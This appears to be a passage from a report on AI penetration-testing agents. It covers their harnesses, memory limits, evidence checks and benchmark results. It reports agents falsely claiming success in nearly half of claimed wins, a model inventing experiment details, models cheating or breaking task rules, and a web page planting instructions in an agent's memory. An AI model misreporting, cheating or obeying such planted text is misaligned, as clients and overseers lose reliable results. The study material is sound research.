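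A correctly completed form can still request the wrong thing. A scan of the payment firm's server would pass every check on the form's fields, and only a check against the scope would stop it. Forms also limit the agent to actions the designers foresaw, and the model has to read a description of each action. In SickHackShark, one of the systems in the study, these descriptions took up about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The harness could resend the descriptions with every call. Some newer systems show the model only a name and short summary for each tool, and load the full instructions when the model picks it.

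The harness must also interpret replies that contain no form. XBow-Comp, another system in the study, treated such a reply as the end of the job. GPT-5.2 sometimes paused to summarise its work after about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds, which ended the run. This was one of several reasons XBow-Comp scored lower with GPT-5.2 (55 of 130 points) than with DeepSeek V3.2 (77), a model that does worse on many general tests.

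It is unclear how strict the interface should be. Tinyctfer, a system built on Claude Code, must test for weaknesses by writing Python scripts and running them through a dedicated tool. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compares it with a plain Claude Code agent that could use a terminal directly. On one task, the plain agent sent a request and immediately saw the site's error message, which specified the input the site would not accept. Tinyctfer had to write and run a script for each attempt, and recorded only that the site had blocked it. The paper concludes that strict rules about tools can hold a strong model back. However, the overall scores were close, with 68 points for Tinyctfer and 69 for the plain agent. Tinyctfer did better on the easy and hard tasks and worse on the medium ones.

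### Tools made for human operators

Many security tools are awkward for an agent to use through any interface, because their makers assumed that a person would be sitting in front of them. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, assessed ten tools for use in a testing system that runs unattended. They had built such a system, Inspectra, and rated each tool from 0 (no cost) to 4 on the engineering needed to let an agent call it, the effort of getting credentials and approvals, the legal permission it requires, and maintenance. Five of the ten show how much the costs differ:

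| Tool | Purpose | Engineering | Approvals | Legal | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Searches source code for weaknesses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ZAP | Explores and tests a running web application | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Prowler | Checks the security settings of cloud accounts | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Nmap | Lists the services open on a network | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| PyRIT | Tests AI models for unsafe behaviour | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

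Inspectra leaves out Nmap and Prowler unless the client asks for them, even though an agent can run either with little preparation. Using Nmap to scan a network without permission can lead to legal action in many countries, and a company may take weeks to grant the read-only access that Prowler needs.

ZAP relies on a person to log in once and hand over the session. Without that, it can finish a scan normally but leave out every page behind the login. In the web shop, it would miss the customers' invoices, where the serious flaw is. Noumi and colleagues recommend using a separate program to log in through a web browser and pass the list of pages to the scanner. This fails if the login also requires a code from somebody's phone, so they say a testing system should state which kinds of login it can handle.

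The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from building one system, and another organisation might rank the tools differently. For example, a company testing its own cloud accounts may already have the access that an outside firm would wait weeks to get.

### More tools and more calls

An agent with more tools does not necessarily do better. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* ran the CyberStrikeAI system with 30 tools and again with 115. It scored 55 points with the smaller set and 58 with the larger, a difference that could easily be chance because each version attempted each task only twice. On one task, the larger set included a tool made for that type of weakness, but the agent never used it and failed. With the smaller set, the agent made up for missing tools by writing its own code. Python scripts rose from 11 per cent of its calls on easy tasks to 29 per cent on medium ones. On hard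 tasks, the agent had no successes with the smaller set and one in eight attempts with the larger.

The number of tool calls is an equally poor guide to performance. One system made 801 calls in its only success on a hard task and finished with 32 points overall, while the two highest-scoring systems used moderate numbers. SickHackShark averaged 155 calls on the easy tasks it solved and 506 on the hard ones, with almost the same mix of tools.

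Models also use the same tools differently. In XBow-Comp, GPT-5.2 tended to write scripts, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to send single commands and read each result. XBow-Comp also lets the main agent delegate work to a second agent. Of the five models tested, only Claude Opus 4.6 did this, on a few of the harder tasks. On one of them, the second agent found the solution, working without the earlier attempts in its context. A component may therefore be valuable with one model even if it looks useless with another.

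### A layer of high-level actions

Singer and colleagues argue that a planner should not have to produce individual commands. They first studied how existing systems failed on ten simulated networks. The best system gave the model a shell and a prompt written with an expert's help. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 per cent of this agent's steps were irrelevant to the goal, and it often got the commands wrong in the remaining steps. One wrong command could keep the agent from reaching a machine and making the later discoveries that depended on it.

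The Incalmo system puts a layer of high-level actions between the model and the tools. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network, and specifies where to carry them out. Ordinary programs then select and run the commands, handling the details the same way every time. Other programs maintain a database of what the agent has learned about the network and work out which routes are open. The model can query these programs for facts instead of keeping everything in its context.

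Incalmo and the shell agent both attacked 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at each network, each limited to 75 minutes. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and the shell agent on 3. Incalmo's successful attempts took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

A system counted as successful on a network if it reached at least one target machine or file in at least one attempt. Incalmo was also fairly consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 28 of the networks. It was less thorough, reaching every target over its five attempts on only 9 networks and at least half the targets on 21. Sometimes the model stopped after reaching one target, although it could have used the layer to find further routes. A client who wanted to know every way into a network would still be missing many of them.

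Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on ten of the networks with ten models. Without the five broad tasks, the models had to choose from 19 small predefined actions, and none succeeded on any network. A fixed menu was therefore not enough, and the actions on it had to be large enough to spare the model the details. Removing access to the database and the route finder did less damage, reducing the number of networks on which the model succeeded by between one and five. With the full layer, smaller models succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with only a shell succeeded on two.

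Much of the expertise is therefore in the layer's ordinary programs. When the researchers replaced all these programs with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. The result of 37 out of 40 measures the model and this expertise together, on networks the same researchers designed. None of the networks had defenders, and all the weaknesses were already known. Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, notes that some of the tooling was built with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would need new tools.

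The three networks where Incalmo failed required scans from both outside and inside. The model did not seem to account for the same scan giving different results from different places. A map of reachable machines is therefore incomplete unless it records where the agent ran each scan.

Newer models can do more of Incalmo's work themselves. In a later comparison by Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 with an ordinary shell stopped before it found any targets. When it used Incalmo, the layer detected the weakness automatically. Sonnet 4.5, using only a shell and standard tools, identified the vulnerable software from the scan results and completed a minority of the networks. Incalmo may therefore make less difference to current models than it did to Sonnet 4.

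### Why long runs lose information

Every tool run adds text for the model to read. In one of the shell agent's runs, 108 commands left 54,000 tokens in the context, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations. Singer and colleagues suspect that this clutter made it harder for the agent to follow its plan. Models can overlook facts in the middle of a long text even when it fits in the context window.

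Once the context window is full, some of the text drops out of the model's input entirely. Noumi and colleagues discovered this when Inspectra produced a report that contradicted its own evidence and described files it had never opened. One model had run the whole test in a single session, and the early evidence was no longer in its window by the time it wrote the report. Nothing had crashed, and the model had no way to detect that anything was missing.

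They worked out how soon this should happen. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the fixed instructions and tool descriptions take up 12,000, leaving 188,000. If each phase of a test adds 28,000 tokens of tool output and reasoning, the window has room for 188,000 ÷ 28,000 ≈ 6.7 phases. If the harness drops the oldest text first, then by the end of the twelfth phase the model has lost the first five phases and part of the sixth.

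Noumi and colleagues give each phase its own short-lived agent, which saves the full evidence in a separate store and passes only a 1,500-token summary to the agent in charge. The same 188,000 tokens of space can then hold about 125 summaries, covering nearly 19 times as many phases. Without summaries, doubling the window to 400,000 tokens would make room for only 13 full phases. They found that larger windows helped less than they had expected, because a larger target produces more raw output while a summary can stay the same length.

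These numbers come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of what a testing agent remembers. A phase may add far more or less than 28,000 tokens, and many harnesses do not simply drop the oldest text. Claude Code, for example, summarises earlier work before the window is full, so it loses detail gradually. The calculation is also optimistic in counting a fact as remembered whenever its text is still in the window.

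Summaries lose detail too, and the losses add up when one summary is based on another, as can happen when an agent reads a large body of source code in batches and carries a summary forward. Again assuming that each summary keeps 85 per cent of the facts from the one before, 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent, of the first batch's detail remains at the fifth batch. Noumi and colleagues advise using the separate store for any fact that must survive, so that the agent can reread it word for word. In the web shop, the list of excluded systems would belong there.

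Sometimes an agent finishes a phase without writing its summary file. If that agent was supposed to check the login pages, the agent in charge receives no login findings, which looks the same as finding no flaws. Noumi and colleagues use a few lines of ordinary code to check for the file and record when it is missing.

Keeping the full record in the context is unreliable, and it also uses many tokens because the model processes the whole record again at each step. In an example from *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, two consecutive steps early in a run use 10,000 and 11,000 input tokens, while two later steps use 40,000 and 41,000. An agent that makes few calls can therefore use as many tokens as a system of several agents that makes many short ones.

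### Notes, summaries and reference libraries

Researchers have tried to repair these losses by adding components. In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4, now several generations old, both alone and in systems made of several modules. Systems whose modules did not share their results tended to repeat commands they had already completed. The researchers tried five additions:

- a memory shared by the whole system
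- messages between agents
- a check on whether the situation called for a particular tool
- a planner that adapted to errors
- monitoring of the target in real time

They report that these significantly improved the modular systems, especially on long tasks and those where conditions kept changing. Two of the systems were the researchers' own reconstructions from published descriptions, so the originals may have behaved differently. In the initial tests, every system failed every task that required intercepting live network traffic, because a model that reads text between tool runs cannot respond within a fraction of a second. Real-time monitoring addressed this weakness, which memory could not fix.

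Later systems often had a memory but used it badly. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* found that Tinyctfer frequently wrote notes but read them in only two of its runs. In one it was summarising the finished test, and in the other the notes led it to keep repeating an approach that did not work. CHYing's designers wrote a tool for saving discoveries but never connected it to any agent. Cruiser looked for information worth saving only every sixth round, so it missed much of what turned up in between.

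SickHackShark handled this better by including its notes in every model call, so the model did not have to look them up. On a task that required the agent to combine several weaknesses, the notes kept earlier discoveries available until the agent needed them, and it completed the chain.

When and how a system shortens its record also matters. CHYing kept only the last ten messages and often repeated its own work. H-Pentest began summarising after 6,400 tokens, before it was clear which clues would be important. PentestGPT v2 waits until the context is 40 per cent full, then summarises the less relevant parts, and cuts more heavily above 70 per cent. In one run of another system, a single tool returned more text than the model's context window could hold, and the session crashed. Summarising afterwards cannot prevent this, so the harness has to limit the output before it reaches the model.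 Henke's AutoPentest keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any output longer than 30,000. This takes little computation, but it would discard a crucial line in the middle.

Some systems also give the model a library of security knowledge. In the study, switching off the library in six systems raised four scores and lowered two, although most of the changes were small. The largest change was in Cruiser, which rose from 42 to 57 points. Its library contained examples of passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it failed at simple login pages. Models also rarely consulted a library unless something prompted them. Cruiser consulted its library in only 9 of its runs. The system with the highest score instead used software to automatically run stored checks for known flaws on every page it found. Removing the library lowered its score from 88 to 84.

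### Facts that go out of date

A fact can stay in memory after it has stopped being true. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports on a review by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. The researchers found that agents often lose track of assets, identities, credentials, sessions, routes and authorisation between the stages of a test.

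In the web shop, a test customer's login session might expire, or the owner might change a password. An agent that has spent an hour on something else could then conclude that the invoice page is secure when the agent has only been logged out. It could also record a password under the wrong account. In larger networks, a route through one machine may close while the agent is working on another. The reviewers attribute most failures in moving between machines to outdated information about the network. Permission to test can also expire, as it does in the shop at the end of each agreed evening.

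Success at separate stages is therefore a poor predictor of success over a whole test. The review cites PentestEval, a benchmark on which complete runs succeeded 31 per cent of the time. It also cites a much better result from Incalmo. This fits the diagnosis, because Incalmo updates its database of the network after each task. But Incalmo was tested on networks without defenders, who might change a password or close a route during a test.

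The reviewers recommend particular care with passwords and other credentials that an agent finds during a test. Before the agent tries one, the system should record:

- where it came from
- who owns it
- which target the agent may try it on
- when it expires
- which method of checking it the client has authorised

The agent might find a password for the payment firm in one of the shop's log files. The password may work, but the firm has not consented to testing. If the system recorded who owns the password and where it may be used, ordinary software could block the attempt. A note containing only "password found" would give the agent no reason to leave it alone. The reviewers also want systems to reverse all their changes to a target, which requires a similar record of each change.

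Stored information can be malicious as well as outdated. One study in the review found that an attacker who controlled a web page could use it to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, which carried over to later sessions and other sites. Recording where each item came from would at least help a person trace such instructions. The reviewers based their recommendations on failures in the published studies and have not tested their overall design as a working system, so nobody yet knows how many of these errors better records would prevent.

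## How the system decides that a finding is real

A testing agent can report that the web shop's invoice page is vulnerable even if the shop never returned another customer's invoice, so the system needs evidence beyond the report that the weakness exists.

### What counts as evidence

The basic evidence for a finding is the target's own output, saved exactly as it arrived. For the invoice flaw, this means the request, a record of which account sent it, and the page the shop returned. The agent also needs a comparison to confirm that it switched accounts, because if it didn't, the shop was only showing a customer her own invoice.

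An error message or a crash is weak evidence of a real finding, because it shows only that the target reacted. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 80 simulated systems whose weaknesses lie in how several programs communicate. It accepts a crash, an error message or a dropped connection as proof only if causing it is the task's stated goal.

Evidence also has to come from the right machine at the right time. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied this with agents that configure networks. They prepared 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a swapped record or predated a later fault. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27, while software that checked each record's source and age rejected them all. *Beyond Automation*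 (2026), a study of people who run penetration tests with a model's help, describes a similar mistake. A report named the wrong machine as the source of some stolen login details, so a client who relied on it would repair the wrong computer.

A finding can be false even when its demonstration works. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 weaknesses in about 25 web applications and ran a demonstration of each one on a local copy. Many were false. Some worked only in the test copy, which the agents had set up themselves, and others made no sense for the application. For example, an agent might show that any visitor to the garden shop can read its delivery prices, which the shop publishes on purpose.

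An agent can also give a correct answer without breaking in, for example by guessing when a task asks how many user accounts a machine has. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether the claimed result occurred from the question of whether information the agent got from the target supports it.

### Why a model is a weak judge of its own work

A model that misreads a page during a test is likely to misread it again when it reviews the test. It may also rely on its own notes, which already contain the mistake. If the model recorded that it had logged in as a second customer when the login had failed, a review of those notes will confirm the finding.

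Readers cannot rely on a model's tone to spot errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a September 2026 exchange in which Anthropic's Fable 5 reported figures accurately but invented parts of the experiment's design, with no obvious change in confidence. The author noticed the inventions only after challenging inconsistencies. This is a single case from outside penetration testing, but it involves a recent and very capable model.

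### An audit of 360 runs

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, measured how often testing systems wrongly report success. They set up 20 targets, each with a flaw publicly disclosed between 2014 and 2023. They told each system which flaw to exploit and what to retrieve, such as the contents of a named file, but did not show it the target's source code or the criteria for success.

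They tested three systems. PentestGPT worked as an assistant, and a person entered its commands without giving advice. PentestAgent, an open-source program from 2025 (not the 2024 design of the same name), ran by itself. EnIGMA is an autonomous agent built for capture-the-flag tasks. Each system attempted each of the 20 tasks three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, for a total of 360 runs.

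The researchers then checked every trajectory by hand. They counted a run as valid only if the target had produced the requested evidence and the agent had obtained it through the specified flaw. Of the 132 successes the systems reported, 69 were valid and 63 (48 per cent) were false.

In some of these cases, the system treated an unrelated response as proof or applied the wrong test of completion. In others, it guessed the answer or reached it by an invalid route. A client might be more lenient about some of the invalid routes, since an agent that gets in through a different flaw has still found a way in.

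### Measuring success and progress

Yu and colleagues use two measures of success and one of progress. To measure progress, they divide each task into milestones, such as identifying the service, confirming that the vulnerable page is reachable and obtaining the requested output. An agent can reach a milestone by any method, but it gets no credit for repeated attempts or unsupported claims.

- Success in one try (Pass@1) = valid runs ÷ all runs
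- Success in three tries (Pass@3) = tasks with at least one valid run out of three ÷ all tasks
- Effective progress of a run = milestones completed ÷ milestones in the task

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks three times each. On the first task, which has four milestones, it completes four, then two, then two. On the second, which has five, it completes one, then two, then two. One of the six runs completes every milestone, so the success rate in one try is 17 per cent. One of the two tasks has such a run, so the success rate in three tries is 50 per cent. Average progress across the two tasks is (4/4 + 1/5) ÷ 2 = 0.60 in the first run and (2/4 + 2/5) ÷ 2 = 0.45 in each of the other two, which gives a mean of 0.50 over the three runs.

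The audited results were:

| System | Model | Success in one try | Success in three tries | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | GPT-4.1 | 6.7% | 15% | 0.42 |
| PentestGPT | GPT-5.1 | 25.0% | 35% | 0.57 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-4.1 | 10.0% | 25% | 0.47 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-5.1 | 31.7% | 50% | 0.60 |
| EnIGMA | GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 45% | 0.44 |
| EnIGMA | GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 45% | 0.43 |

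The best combination solved half the tasks within three tries. The newer model helped PentestGPT and PentestAgent a lot but made no clear difference to EnIGMA.

The two success measures rank the systems differently. With GPT-5.1, EnIGMA solved nine tasks at least once but succeeded in only 12 of its 27 runs on them. PentestGPT solved seven and succeeded in 15 of 21 runs. A client who pays for a single test would care about this consistency. He et al. cite an evaluation that repeated one scenario many times and found success rates from 25 to 85 per cent, depending on the agent. An agent that succeeds 25 per cent of the time has a 58 per cent chance (1 − 0.75³) of succeeding at least once in three tries.

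Counting success in three tries also assumes that somebody can tell which try worked. In the audit, the researchers checked each try by hand. If a client had relied only on the systems' own reports, nearly half of the reported successes would have been false.

### Where the runs stalled and why

The audit left 291 failed runs, and Yu and colleagues identified the phase in which the main problem arose in each. Only 6 per cent stalled while finding the target and its services. The largest group, 39 per cent, stalled while confirming where the flaw could be reached, and 16 per cent while preparing the conditions for the attack, such as logging in. Another 35 per cent stalled during the attack, and 4 per cent while collecting the proof.

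They also labelled the causes, and a run could have several:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Knows the flaw but cannot build a working attack | 81% |
| Repeats a failed step within the same run | 67% |
| Assumes that missing programs, files or other resources are available | 56% |
| Drifts into side tasks | 56% |
| Accepts wrong or incomplete evidence as success | 50% |
| Connects the flaw to the wrong page, component or condition | 43% |
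| Chooses a suitable tool but uses it wrongly | 40% |
| Repeats a mistake from an earlier run | 36% |
| Gets partway in but fails to obtain the required proof | 8% |

Two researchers labelled the runs independently, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. Their agreement on the full set averaged 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. Repeating a mistake from an earlier run is also an odd cause to count, because the three runs of each task were independent. Deng and colleagues had attributed most failures to planning and lost information, but the most common cause here is difficulty building the attack.

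Agents accepted bad evidence in about 145 failed runs, more than twice the number of false successes. Many of these errors must therefore have happened partway through a run, when an agent decided that a step had worked and built on it. In one run, PentestGPT received an error response and continued as if its command had executed.

Few runs failed mainly at the stage of collecting proof, so most false successes probably came after the attack had already gone wrong. Better checking would stop the false reports but would not get the agent into the target, though it could prompt the agent to keep trying while it still had time and money left.

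A newer model did not reliably reduce the share of failed runs that involved bad evidence. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, that share fell from 32 to 7 per cent in PentestGPT but rose from 81 to 90 per cent in EnIGMA.

Both models are more than a year old as of December 2026. The audit covered only three systems, and its tasks were mostly web applications with known flaws. It is therefore not enough evidence to assume that half of a current product's reported successes are false. Repeats of the audit with newer models would be better evidence.

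### A separate check on the raw output

Yu and colleagues propose that a check outside the loop that carried out the attack should decide whether a task is complete. Ordinary code would first search the raw output for the required file contents, command output or flag. A model would help only with ambiguous or unstructured evidence and could not replace the code's check. The system would record any failed check so that the agent did not continue on a false assumption. Yu and colleagues did not build or test this design.

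In the web shop, the tester could give one test customer an unusual made-up name. A short program would then search for that name in the page the shop returned to the other customer. A model might be useful if the page showed only part of an invoice, such as a postcode and a total.

In ProtoArena, monitors record network traffic and logs where the agent cannot alter them. Fixed rules reject a run if, for example, the measured effect is too small or the agent made too many attempts. Two models then review the runs that pass. They treat the agent's plans and claimed scores as statements of intent, and they cannot overturn a rejection by the rules. Miao and colleagues report that the reviewers' final verdicts agreed with those of human experts.

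Another approach is to repeat the attack. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), agents search for inputs that crash a program. After the session, a separate program reruns every saved input and counts only the distinct crashes that recur.

During the test itself, the software in a recent version of PentestGPT accepts an observation only if the text is an exact, unbroken piece of real output. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested this version with Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than those in the audit. In its standard form, PentestGPT completed all nine runs they counted, three on each of three public practice machines. The researchers required direct proof of each success, but solutions to these machines are online and the model may have remembered them.

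Three more runs with Claude Opus 5 on a longer target used up their budgets without getting in, and their records contained no proof of access. The rule cannot prevent every error, though, because an agent can copy a line exactly and still misunderstand it.

A second model does not necessarily catch what the first one missed. Zhang and colleagues gave two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, 24 evidence files with four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 24. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted six sound files, but the researchers had written it specifically for those four kinds of defect.

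Models judge results better when they have to run checks instead of only giving an opinion. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which models break a result into separate claims, test them and keep the evidence, while ordinary software combines the test outcomes into a verdict. On 445 records of agents doing command-line tasks, this system was more accurate than the best one tested in which a model simply scored the work.

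Fixed checks also make mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judged results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that fixed checkers sometimes marked correct work as failed. Model judges caught about twice as many of these errors when they could see the screenshots. A system such as ProtoArena, which uses models only to review results that its rules accept, cannot recover a real success that the rules reject.

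### When the target's answers are false

Raw output is reliable evidence only if the target's responses are accurate. Defenders can set up false responses to mislead an intruder, and *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle them. Software placed between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable practice shop altered certain responses but left the shop's flaws in place. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, completed 450 runs, half with altered responses and half without.

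A run counted as having a supported finding only if the agent obtained real evidence of a flaw, reported it and backed the report with evidence from its trajectory. One flaw let a customer read another customer's basket. The software disguised the first two responses that revealed this flaw but left the third unchanged, and the share of runs with a supported finding fell from 45 to 40 per cent. Another flaw exposed password data in a login token. The software removed the data from one token, but the agent could get an unaltered token by logging in again. The share for this flaw fell from 84 to 59 per cent.

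When the agents tested a flaw in how the shop handled database queries, the software altered every response that matched its rules. Supported findings fell from 44 per cent to zero, although the researchers had confirmed that the flaw could still be proved another way. The agents typically took 14 more actions than in the matching normal runs but did not find this alternative. A long test with many actions is therefore not evidence that the agent has checked a flaw properly.

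### The arithmetic of two checks

Noumi and colleagues calculated how much a second check can help. In their example, a tester tries to make a chatbot break its rules, and a scoring program decides whether each attempt succeeded. They had seen such a program report many successes, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed. A simple scorer that looks for telltale phrases catches 90 per cent of the real successes but also flags 30 per cent of the failures. A second judge receives only the flagged attempts, and accepts 85 per cent of the real successes among them and 10 per cent of the false alarms.

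| Stage | Real successes | False alarms | Precision (share of reports that are real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 45 | 285 | 45 ÷ 330 = 0.14 |
| After the second check | 38 | 29 | 38 ÷ 67 = 0.57 |

The first check performs badly because even a moderate error rate among 950 failures produces far more false alarms than there are real successes. The second check cuts the reports a person must read from 330 to 67. It also discards about seven real successes, so the two checks together miss 12 of the original 50.

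The odds give the same result. Before any check, the odds that an attempt succeeded are 50 to 950, or 0.053. Each check multiplies the odds by its catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 for the first and 0.85 ÷ 0.1 = 8.5 for the second. The final odds are 0.053 × 3 × 8.5 = 1.34, so the precision is 1.34 ÷ 2.34 = 0.57.

This multiplication works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. If the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, all 285 false alarms get through and precision stays at 0.14. If it repeats the first check's mistake on half of them and judges the rest independently, about 157 get through and precision rises only to 0.20.

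Noumi and colleagues conclude that giving the same model a different prompt does not create a second check. They recommend checking findings with a model from another company, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. Their system, Inspectra, does not yet have such a check. The error rates in the example are illustrative, not measured.

The method also applies to penetration tests. In the audit, 69 of 132 reported successes were real, a precision of 0.52. A second check with the error rates above would keep about 59 of the real successes and 6 of the false ones, raising precision to 0.90. Nobody has shown that a judge for penetration tests achieves those error rates.

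### Results that nobody could judge

Sometimes a check gives no answer, for example because the shop stops responding. Recording this as "no flaw found" makes an untested page look safe.

Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, could record an attempt as unsuccessful when its scorer had been unable to evaluate it. The unevaluated attempts are unlikely to be a random sample, since an AI company's filter may block or cut off a response precisely because the attack was starting to work.

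Suppose the scorer cannot judge 40 per cent of the real successes and 10 per cent of the failures. If the system counts all of these as failures, the scorer finds only 27 of the 50 real successes (54 per cent) instead of 45 (90 per cent). The product then looks safer than it is, and the missed successes may include some of the most serious problems.

Noumi and colleagues classify each attempt as confirmed, rejected or unscoreable. An attempt is unscoreable if the call failed, the money for the second check ran out, or the judge's answer changed when the question was reworded. The report should list these attempts as gaps in coverage.

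A report can also give a range to account for missing verdicts. If an agent checks 40 pages of the shop, finds flaws in two, clears 30 and cannot judge eight, between two and ten pages are flawed, assuming its other verdicts are right. Chen and colleagues treat their missing results this way. Among agents that had found the basket flaw under normal conditions, 13 of the 21 with a known result (62 per cent) also found it when the responses were altered. Counting all the missing results as failures lowers the rate to 50 per cent, and counting them all as successes raises it to 69 per cent.

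Running the test again is better when there is time. Miao and colleagues repeat runs spoiled by a tool error, a broken test environment or incomplete evidence. Lovelace and colleagues instead exclude runs that ended because of a crash, a refusal by the model's provider or a budget that ran out while the agent was still making progress. Excluding them keeps outside problems from counting as bad reasoning, but their perfect score then describes only the runs they kept. A client would also want to know how often the system failed to finish.

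### What false findings cost

An agent can produce a report in minutes, but the recipient may need days to find out whether it is true. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes one report that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session and crash. Reviewing such reports was exhausting, and on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws.

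Larger organisations have the same problem. Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

The quality of reports to curl later improved, and few are now fabricated. But the project still receives many reports, and several people often report the same flaw after running the same tools. Many reports describe a real bug that is not a security weakness, because the models are still poor at judging context. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer because a reviewer cannot dismiss them at a glance. Reports rarely include a fix, although fixing a flaw is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed it.

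## How well these systems test: benchmarks and live networks

A testing agent's score depends heavily on the kind of target it faces. Researchers use five main kinds of evaluation, and each leaves out something a client would care about.

| Evaluation | What a good result shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | The agent can exploit a weakness in one small target | Choosing where to look, and telling serious flaws from trivial ones |
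| Known vulnerabilities in real software | The agent can recognise and use a published flaw | Flaws in code that a client wrote itself |
| Ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines | The agent can link many steps across machines | Real users and, in most ranges, defenders |
| Live networks, tested with permission | The agent can find real flaws among ordinary machines | A complete list of flaws to compare its findings with |
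| Public bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws | Owners accept the agent's reports as real | How many targets the agent tried, and what it missed |

Practice targets nearly always have a weakness to find, so an agent can keep trying until it finds one. A tester hired to check a real website may be looking at a secure page and has to decide when to stop. Some benchmarks also recognise only one way in, so an agent that finds another may receive no credit.

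Benchmarks usually don't penalise an agent for making noise or causing damage. It can send thousands of password guesses to a practice login page, but doing this to a live shop might lock out the staff or alert a defender. Defences can also greatly reduce an agent's success. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark listed by He and colleagues, some targets sat behind a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. Every agent scored zero on those tasks, although stronger models have appeared since.

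Scores also rise when the answers are in a model's training data. In CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark in the same survey, researchers detected 71 cases of memorised solutions, and removing them reduced success by 29 per cent.

Some agents reach the flag by breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an experiment by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took shortcuts or did things the task explicitly prohibited.

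### Where capability stood in 2026

AISI has two ranges, each imitating a small company network with no defenders. The agent starts with access to one part of the network and must work through the rest. The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a late version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

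These runs could use up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI expects that larger token budgets would improve the results further. The current ranges have no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the results show what a model can do on an unmonitored network. AISI plans to add active defences.

On shorter tasks, AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. With a small budget of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was 16 minutes. Among leading models, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then well exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

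AISI can therefore no longer measure the best models properly with this set of tasks. The long horizons are also uncertain because they depend on only six tasks, for which AISI has few human timings. It timed experts on just over a third of all the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

The strongest evidence from later in the year comes from tests on software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company ran with OpenAI. One set, FrontierCyber, contains 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each gives the model a goal whose completion can be checked automatically, but nobody has prepared a way to reach it. To reach it, the model may have to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the product's maker.

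| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attack scenarios with many stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

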